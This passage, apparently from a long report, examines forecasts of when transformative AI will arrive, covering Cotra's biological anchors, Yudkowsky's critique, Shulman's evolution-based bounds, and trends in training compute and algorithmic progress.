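If training needs a mixture of short and long examples, the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

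### The six anchors and their weights

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, then raised | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | About half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, horizon of about 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | About 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
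| Neural network, long horizon | About a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10²⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | Higher still | 10% |

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra raised this figure about a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 was trained on as much text as 100 people could read in their lifetimes, and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge that a model has to learn. She still gave this estimate little weight because no company had trained transformative AI, though one probably could have for between $30 million and $1 billion if the estimate were right.

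She applied the same reasoning to all the anchors. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP. She ruled out requirements below that and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than through all possible brains. But a mouse's genome is about the same size. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that could learn new video games would have cost only a few million dollars to train in 2020, and Cotra thought the lack of such a model counted strongly against the idea.

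For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared.

The report is more than 200 pages long with its appendices, and Epoch AI suspected that few people had read all of it. Later summaries give different figures. *Biological Anchors* gives 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ for the three horizons, one to two orders of magnitude below Cotra's medians. It matches her figure of 10⁴¹ for evolution, but Alexander's 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵.

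### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that none of these anchors helps predict when AI will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only of the first. Biology adds a single data point, the computing power that evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike those of engineers. Yudkowsky's objection about the brain's 20 watts applies here too, since he thinks brains and machines use computation too differently for the totals to be a guide.

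*Biological Anchors* illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when space travel will be possible. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year when shipyards can build something that large. Better measurements of the moon wouldn't improve the forecast.

Yudkowsky also thinks that such estimates are predictably too high. He recalls that someone calculated in about 2006 that evolution had taken roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AI was far away. The calculation assumed that nobody would find a more efficient method than repeating evolution. Researchers then turned to gradient descent, which improves a network through many small corrections and needs far less compute. Yudkowsky expected that someone would find a still more efficient method long before anyone had enough compute to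 use gradient descent on a network of 300 trillion parameters. Averaging several anchors doesn't correct the error if they all leave out such improvements.

Cotra accounted for better methods by assuming that the compute needed to train a human-level system halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that a steady rate can't represent a change of method. By his calculation, Cotra's rate implies that programmers with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched professional Go players by using 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo. He found this absurd because deep learning had barely begun in 2006.

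### Replies to Yudkowsky

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that the anchors help to bound the date of AI's arrival rather than pinpoint it, by estimating when known methods would probably be enough if companies simply scaled them up. AI could still arrive earlier by another route, and people with separate reasons to expect it soon need not change their minds.

This answers the objection that Cotra assumed nobody would invent anything, but it also weakens her result. If the estimate is an upper bound, its median should be later than the forecaster's best guess. In *Biological Anchors*, Cotra says the compute needed for one huge training run could be too high or too low a guide, so she compromised by treating it as a central estimate. Yudkowsky's argument about the direction of the error applies to that central estimate.

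In February 2026, Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten that no new paradigm had overturned the trends Cotra relied on. AI had improved mostly through larger data centres and steadily better use of them. He thought Yudkowsky had still been right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, because it would come early if deep learning succeeded quickly, as it did, or if something replaced it. Alexander attributed most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress and little to the anchors.

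Since 2024, AI companies have got better answers from models by letting them reason for longer before they reply. One critic saw this as the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky had predicted. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier steps in the series had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Others replied that long reasoning soon becomes expensive, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Either way, training compute alone has become a poorer measure of what a model can do.

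Alexander also argued that the strange anchors have little effect on the result. Removing every anchor except the medium-horizon neural network barely changes the model's estimates. The three anchors with lower medians have 35 per cent of the weight between them, and everything above the medium anchor also has 35 per cent, so the overall median falls near the middle of the medium anchor's distribution with or without the others.

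The critic compared this with an economist who predicts 2.5 per cent growth, with a small chance of total collapse because Christ returns and a small chance of an enormous boom because aliens arrive. The extremes cancel out, but they would give a government reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. The objection is fair, because the cancellation shows only that Cotra's weights are balanced and doesn't independently support a horizon of nine hours or a model ten times the size of the brain. The outer anchors also widen the spread. Most of her probability for an early date comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and without them the forecast would look much more certain.

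Alexander thinks recent models have ruled out the short horizon, because they already complete tasks that take people hours. But he relies on METR's task time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon measures how long a model waits for feedback in training. Language models spend most of their early training predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost immediately. If a model trained mainly like this can do tasks that take people hours, short-horizon training may produce more capable models than she expected. But companies now also train models on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed.

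### Applying the method to vision

A forecaster can test the method by applying it to abilities that AI already has. Critics argue that it fails this test for vision, because it would predict that networks are still far from seeing as well as a monkey, when they already rival the primate visual cortex at recognising objects.

Carlsmith's guesses about vision help show the size of the problem. His low guess was that recognising images takes 0.01 per cent of the brain. With Cotra's ratios, a network of that size would perform 10¹² FLOP/s, have 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and need about 4 × 10¹¹ examples. Even with the shortest horizon she considered, one second, training would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the image-recognition network ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, 40,000 times less.

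Some of that gap exists because ResNet-152 can't do everything human vision does. Carlsmith allowed a factor of 100 for such shortcomings, which would still leave a gap of several hundred times. Recognising an image gives immediate feedback, so a long horizon can't explain the rest. The error would have to be in the model size, the data or the guess about the brain.

A defender of the method doubted that AI had matched whole animals such as bees or ravens, which would make those comparisons a poor test. The defender accepted that vision was harder to explain and wanted to see the mathematics worked out. Cotra's framework implied that 2020 models should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which had seemed to her consistent with what they could do. She had also used vision as evidence against the evolution anchor, since networks had learned to recognise objects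 with vastly less computation than evolution used.

### Estimating the requirement from language models

Some forecasters use trends in language models instead of comparisons with the brain. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch, developed a framework of this kind in 2023. It starts from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people wrote. Their average error, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as training compute grows. The loss approaches a floor because human writing is not perfectly predictable.

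The gap between a model's loss and the floor determines how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If the gap is 0.01 per token, measured in natural-logarithm units, the judge gains an average of 0.01 units of evidence from each token. Reaching odds of ten to one takes 2.3 units, the natural logarithm of ten, so the judge needs about 230 tokens. If the gap were a tenth as large, the judge would need about 2,300.

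If a judge couldn't tell a model's research papers from those of human scientists, the model could presumably do the intellectual work behind them. The forecaster therefore chooses a length of text, works out how small the gap between the model's writing and human writing must be for a judge to be unable to tell them apart at that length, and uses the scaling law to estimate the compute needed.

The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model must produce while passing for human. Under the scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their language model Chinchilla, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the model's text and human text by only about 30 per cent, so passing for human over ten times as much text requires roughly three million times the compute.

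Barnett treated the result as an upper bound, because a model may do good research long before it can imitate a researcher perfectly, and companies may find better ways to train it than imitation. His framework's distribution peaked at around 10³⁵ FLOP. One critic thought this too high and suggested about 10²⁹ FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than was used to train GPT-4. Barnett replied that his own estimate centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude.

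This approach avoids Yudkowsky's objection to relying on biology but requires a long extrapolation. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that the scaling laws must hold far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Epoch also found inconsistencies in the Chinchilla law, and correcting them makes the forecast dates earlier. The floor also applies only to one type of network trained on one kind of data. A different network could have a different floor, so reaching this one isn't the same as reaching human ability.

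### The anchors and the largest training runs

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies often keep these figures secret, so there may have been larger runs. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, and the anchors are based on 2020 methods, so a fair comparison must include five years of algorithmic progress. If methods improved threefold each year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, the total gain was about 240-fold, and Grok 4's effective compute was about 10²⁹ FLOP.

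| Anchor | Median FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's physical compute | Multiple of its effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, as raised by Cotra | 10²⁸ | 20 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20,000 | 80 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million | 25,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 200 billion | 800 million |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 800 billion |

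Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the computation a human brain performs through childhood and early adulthood, and Grok 4 didn't transform the economy. That counts against the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, but it doesn't rule out a requirement a few orders of magnitude higher, because Cotra gave this anchor a long upper tail. In effective compute, the short-horizon anchor is now less than two orders of magnitude away and the medium-horizon anchor more than five. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, AI as capable as Cotra had in mind is still several years away at recent growth rates.

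Planned data centres could support training runs an order of magnitude larger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a single run that used the whole site for a month could reach about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the training compute of Grok 4. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters estimate the chance that some developer will pass 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

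## Using evolution and primate brains to spread the probability

Estimates of the training compute needed range from about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a human lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, based on all of animal evolution, and nobody knows which is most accurate. Shulman sets a lower and an upper bound, spreads his probability over the orders of magnitude between them, and then looks at how fast AI companies are increasing their training compute through that range.

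### The two bounds

Evolution provides the upper bound on the computation needed. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman described his reasoning from the 2000s, before deep learning took off. Evolution produced human intelligence by keeping helpful random changes, so a blind search is enough if it is large enough. Engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste. They can select for intelligence constantly, while evolution also had to select for strong muscles and resistance to malaria. They don't have to repeat the same fatal mutation a billion times. Gradient descent computes a useful change for every connection in a network at once, and the network keeps what it has learned, while animals pass on little more than their DNA. Shulman therefore found it very implausible that AI would need as much computation as evolution.

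Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would take to repeat evolution on a computer:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiply by ten to allow for all other animals.
2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run 10³⁴ neurons at once.
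3. A neuron costs anywhere from about 1 FLOP/s, in models that treat groups of neurons as a unit, to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in the most detailed models.
4. The computer therefore needs 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total.

The paper lists 10³¹ FLOP/s as the low end, but its inputs give 10³⁴. Cotra's evolution anchor is close to the low end of the corrected range.

Shulman and Bostrom did not know how much computation an engineer would save by avoiding evolution's waste, but thought it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce the highest total to about 3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, and a saving of 25 would reduce it to about 3 × 10²⁶, less than xAI used to train Grok 4. Evolution is good evidence that some finite amount of computation is enough, but the amount is uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude or more.

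For the lower bound, Shulman used a fruit fly that lives for one minute. With the simplest neuron model in the 2012 paper, at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, that comes to about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. Shulman doubted that computers could achieve general intelligence with far less computation than brains use, though they can do this for some tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's computation because its circuits are fast and reliable, and nobody could rewire an ant to do the same.

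That leaves a wide range in between. Shulman said that in the 2000s he would have spread his probability roughly evenly, with some around 10²⁵ operations, some around 10³⁰ and some around 10³⁵. He would then have lowered the chance of human-level AI in the next five or ten years, because nothing in 2005 looked close to it.

### How fast training runs cross the range

Shulman put the growth in training compute since 1952 at perhaps 24 orders of magnitude. Counting back that far from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 20 operations, which a person could do on paper. Growth since 2010 has been about four times as fast as before. If each order of magnitude is equally likely to be the one that lets AI match human researchers, a typical year after 2010 had about four times the chance of reaching that point as a typical year before it.

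Suppose, using invented bounds, that a forecaster is sure the requirement lies between 10²⁰ and 10⁴² FLOP and spreads the probability evenly over those 22 orders of magnitude, giving each about 4.5 per cent. If training runs then reach 10²⁶ FLOP and human-level AI doesn't appear, the forecaster rules out the first six orders of magnitude and shares their probability among the other 16, which now have 6.25 per cent each.

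Suppose effective compute grows tenfold per year for eight years, until companies can't raise their spending any faster, and then tenfold per decade.

| Year | Orders of magnitude crossed that year | Orders of magnitude left at its start | Chance of success that year, if there has been none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of the scale-up | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Eighth year of the scale-up | 1 | 9 | 11% |
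| First year after the scale-up | 0.1 | 8 | 1.3% |

Half of the probability falls in the eight years of fast growth, and the other half is spread over the next 80 years. If success hasn't come yet, the chance of it coming in a given year rises during the fast growth, because each year without success rules out some of the possibilities. That chance then falls to about a ninth of its peak when growth slows.

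Shulman reached a similar conclusion in 2023. He thought that in roughly ten years, the scale-up would close about half of the remaining gap between current compute and the amount needed to reproduce evolution by brute force. He therefore put about half of his probability on that decade, assuming people build such AI at all. The fast progress of language models then made him more confident.

The result depends heavily on the bounds. If the forecaster in the example moves the upper bound to 10⁵⁰, the same eight years contain only a third of the probability, while an upper bound of 10³⁴ gives them all of it. Shulman and Bostrom's figures allow either bound. The forecaster also chooses to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, for lack of better information.

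Growth in physical compute alone would probably not cover half the distance from GPT-4 to Cotra's evolution anchor in a decade. Half the distance is about eight orders of magnitude. The largest known training run grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, a little over two years, and at that pace it would grow by six orders of magnitude in ten years. Better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

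### Whether a larger brain made humans clever

This way of forecasting assumes that more computation eventually produces human-level ability. When Patel pressed Shulman on why he expected that, part of his answer was about primates. Larger networks with more training might reach human-level ability if a human brain is mostly a larger ape brain with more time to learn, but they might never reach it if human intelligence depends on some special feature of the human brain.

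The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brains and counting the cell nuclei that remain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from her research group, reports that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. It has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the usual share of those neurons is in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Only the total number of neurons stands out. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of brain development, humans have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans. Shulman added that human brains are more than three times as large as those of chimpanzees and that human childhoods are longer, which in AI terms correspond to a larger model and a longer training run.

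Elephants are an obvious problem for this argument because they have more neurons than people, but most of those neurons are outside the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times as many as in a person, with 251 billion of them in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons for humans and 6 to 11 billion for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants.

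Humans come first if the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters. There are reasons to think it is, but choosing the one region where humans lead is also convenient, and the lead could be as small as 12 billion to 11 billion. The total for the whole human brain is usually given as 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that it could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. At the low end, humans would have about twice as many neurons as a gorilla instead of three times. Neuron counts are also a poor guide to cognitive ability across distantly related species. Honeybees can count and tell "same" from "different" with fewer than a million neurons.

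Differences among people are another source of evidence. Shulman cited large brain-scan studies in which the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability was 0.25 to 0.3. Brain size therefore accounts for only about 6 to 9 per cent of the variation in ability. He used the lower figure to estimate what a brain of twice the size would gain:

1. People's brains differ in size by a standard deviation of about 10 per cent. Shulman counted a doubling as about eight standard deviations.
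2. Multiply by the correlation, 0.25. The gain in ability is two standard deviations, enough to take an average person past about 98 per cent of people.
3. The brain's share of the body's energy would rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

This helped him explain why evolution didn't produce brains that use even more energy. For most of history, many people died of famine and infectious disease. An ancestor who spent that much more energy on a brain would have had less for the immune system and would have been more likely to starve.

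The same numbers suggest that brain size alone doesn't explain human ability. If a doubling counts as eight standard deviations of size, a tripling counts as almost 13, which adds only about three standard deviations of ability. A person three standard deviations below average can usually still talk and learn from teachers, which chimpanzees can't do nearly as well. The correlation is unreliable that far outside the data, but something besides size probably explains much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

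Shulman's account is compatible with this. He thinks that language and technology made large brains much more useful, because children could learn from everyone around them. Other primates sometimes invent a trick, such as fishing for termites with a stick, and their neighbours copy it. But they don't actively teach it, so the trick is easily lost. Even humans can lose skills in small groups. The people of Tasmania, for example, gave up some of their fishing techniques after being cut off from the mainland. Once people gained knowledge faster than they lost it, a larger brain and a longer childhood became an overall advantage.

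A long childhood is nearly worthless to most animals because they are likely to die before it ends. An animal with a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months, for example, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living for 30 months. Neural networks don't face predators or famine, and they can train on what people have already written down. If culture explains much of human ability, AI can start from the knowledge that culture has built up. But the primate record would then be weaker evidence about the effect of computation, because humans had both more neurons and more to learn than other primates.

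AI itself provides more direct evidence. Shulman said that sceptics had repeatedly named problems they thought neural networks could never overcome because of some fundamental limitation. One was the Winograd schema, a sentence in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Another was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In his experience, problems like these kept going away as the models grew.

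### Whether human evolution was a fluke

The upper bound assumes that evolution would usually produce intelligence with the resources it had on Earth. But people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve. Even if that happened on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that it had happened on theirs. A computer that repeated Earth's evolution once would then almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and the compute required could be many orders of magnitude above the bound.

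How much this objection matters depends on an unsettled problem in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. There are two leading views about what you should conclude:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1 per cent are. You should be about 99 per cent confident of heads.
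- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) also tells you to favour possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely before you learn your room number. The room number then cancels the advantage exactly, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the objection that intelligence may have evolved by a fluke has almost no force. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. But the same reasoning makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as one starts by giving that a nonzero probability. Many people would take this as a reason to reject SIA.

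Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), human intelligence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every observer would find that their own species had evolved it. Only developments that our existence didn't require can be evidence. Octopuses are the best example. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago, and all of them are clever. Complex learning therefore evolved several times on Earth.

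Luck could still have played a part that this evidence doesn't rule out. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. Octopus brains may work in a way that wouldn't scale to human ability. No other living species has reached the human level, though this may be because humans took over the niche and drove their closest competitors extinct. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection fails completely under the self-indication assumption (SIA) and is weaker under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

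In 2023 Shulman thought the possibility that intelligence may have evolved through luck wasn't very important. If the lucky step was the first cell or the first nervous system, AI developers can skip it, because they already exist and have computers. This answer is weaker if the luck came later, between apes and humans, but researchers still have working human brains to study. In the 2000s Shulman expected this research to lead to AI by about the middle of the century if nobody found the algorithms sooner. Since then, AI has advanced without much help from neuroscience.

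A forecaster can account for the remaining doubt by reserving some probability for the chance that evolution was a fluke and the requirement is out of reach. If the forecaster in the example above reserves 20 per cent, the probability of success during the eight years of fast growth falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If those years pass without success, the probability of a fluke rises from 20 per cent to a third.

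### Whether brains are too large for their training

An animal's chance of surviving to adulthood falls exponentially as its childhood gets longer, while twice as much training costs an AI company only about twice as much. One would therefore expect evolution to have produced brains that are large for the amount they learn.

DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training data, gives a rough estimate of how much data a human brain would need. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse counts as a parameter, and the brain takes in ten examples a second, it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ examples, which would take about six million years. Shulman likewise said that a human-sized brain should have "many millions of years of education".

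If the total amount of computation stays fixed, the law instead favours a much smaller brain that learns for much longer. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses an estimate of this kind, in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years. A rough calculation shows how such a figure can come about:

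1. Assume 10¹⁵ synapses and one useful example every ten seconds. In 32 years, the brain gets 10⁸ examples.
2. The computation is proportional to synapses times examples, which is 10²³.
3. Keep that product the same, but use 20 examples per parameter. The result is about 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.4 × 10¹² examples.
4. This model is 14,000 times smaller than the brain and learns for 14,000 times as long, or about 450,000 years.

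A person has roughly 90,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee, and a million years is about 30,000 times as long as 32 years, so the calculation is fairly close to the honeybee comparison. But under the earlier assumptions of 10¹⁴ synapses and ten examples a second, the ideal model is only about 450 times smaller than the brain and learns for 14,000 years. The comparison depends on what counts as one example, and nobody knows how to count examples for a brain.

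James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts the honeybee estimate. There are good reasons to doubt it even apart from the counting problem. DeepMind measured the law on one kind of network that learned from text, and brains may follow a different law. People learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, so the best balance between size and data could differ for brains. A very small brain may also be unable to hold everything a human expert knows, however long it learns.

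The weaker claim, that brains get too little training for their size, is easier to accept. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes the brain as "severely undertrained" and points out that people spend little of their time on focused study. Based on this and possible improvements to the brain's algorithms, it estimates that AI could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient at learning than a human. It adds another 5 orders of magnitude for today's AI to catch up with the brain, assuming GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. That gap is less than 3 orders of magnitude if measured from Grok 4, which used about 500 times a human lifetime's computation.

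This is a reason to move some probability towards the lower end of the range, because a system as capable as a person might need far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. It is weaker support for an early date, because brains learn well from so little training by using better learning methods than current AI's, and the smaller requirement will apply only once companies find methods as good.

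## Projecting how fast computing power and algorithms improve

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster divides the gap between the requirement and today's effective compute by yearly growth, with both measured in orders of magnitude. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude and effective compute gains one a year, the requirement is met in eight years. Growth in effective compute comes from four factors that multiply together: how much companies spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar buys, how long the run lasts, and how much computation better algorithms save.

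### Spending, chips and the length of a run

The first three factors determine how many operations a training run performs. Outsiders can estimate this number from the model or from the hardware. A common rule for language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 10¹² parameters that trains on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware estimate is the product of the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. For example, 30,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 58 days, also perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

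Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, has the latest growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

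The first two rates multiply to 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. Longer runs don't need a separate factor if the cost counts chip time, because using the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Run length also can't keep growing for long. Extending a run from one month to four gives four times the compute, but two more fourfold increases would make it last more than five years.

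Chip performance per dollar improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the gain in computation per dollar over six decades at about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown faster, at 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending.

It is less clear whether the largest runs still follow the trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 6 a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval). If it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, and no run that large is publicly known. Companies may be keeping such runs secret, but they have also found other uses for their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained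 GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the further training that follows text prediction.

### Dividing the distance by the growth rate

The most advanced language model in 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose human-level AI would take 10³³ FLOP with that year's methods, ten orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude annually and would close that gap in 18 years, in 2038. Growth of 10.7-fold a year adds 1.03 orders of magnitude annually, which would shorten the time to a little under ten years.

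The 3.6-fold annual growth that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra is Epoch's figure for physical compute alone, without gains from algorithms. Cotra's own long-run rates multiply to about 2.4 a year, and at that rate ten orders of magnitude take 26 years. Her requirement was also usually higher than 10³³ FLOP. Her medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, was 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 30 years, which is roughly how her median came to fall in the early 2050s.

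In 2025 John Crox compared the rates in Cotra's model, and in Davidson's later one, with Epoch's data and projections. Combined with the product of Cotra's own rates, the comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Forecast growth per year | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Nearly right | Slightly higher |
| Computation per dollar | Nearly right | Slightly higher |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Growing |
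| Physical compute, the product of these | About 1.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | About 2.4× | 10.7× |

A forecast of physical compute can be off by a factor of two even when the estimate for each factor is nearly right, because small errors in the same direction multiply. If three factors each turn out 25 per cent higher than forecast, their product is almost double the forecast.

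The simple division shows how much each error matters. Growth of 11.5 orders of magnitude takes 15 years, until 2035, with Cotra's rate for physical compute and Epoch's for algorithms. It takes 17 years with Epoch's rate for physical compute and Cotra's for algorithms, and 11 years, until 2031, with both of Epoch's rates.

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress, which seems right for the years up to 2025. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly at first, and her forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was almost exact. The slower growth in physical compute that she predicted applies mainly to later years, so that prediction could still prove correct.

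Faster growth also explains only part of the change in Davidson's model. Crox's new growth rates moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2034. He reached about 2030 by also lowering the compute requirement, arguing that AI systems in 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the requirement was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The corrected date of 2031 can't settle whether her estimate is right, because it shows only that an early date is compatible with it. The estimate remains untested until someone builds such an AI.

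### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much compute each one needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

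She also had some evidence from outside deep learning. Over 21 years, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra then slowed the rate further, to a halving every two to three years. Recognising images is a narrow task with a clear score, and large groups of researchers had worked directly on improving that score. Researchers could not do the same for transformative AI because no such system existed to measure. Progress would have to come indirectly, from methods developed for other tasks, and might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with this adjustment.

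Her adjustment to Hernandez and Brown's rate accounts for about a third of the gap, in orders of magnitude, between her 1.3-fold rate and Epoch's threefold rate. The rest is the difference between Hernandez and Brown's rate and Epoch's. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, the simple division would have given 2043 instead of 2050.

The study's rate was low partly because AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the savings available at that level. Harder tasks had more room for improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later study of the same image test, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which the compute needed halved every 9 months. But even for this well-studied task, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez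 and Brown's 16 months.

### Measuring progress in language models

Few researchers can afford to retrain large language models from different years, so most estimates use published results. Anson Ho reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and describes two common methods.

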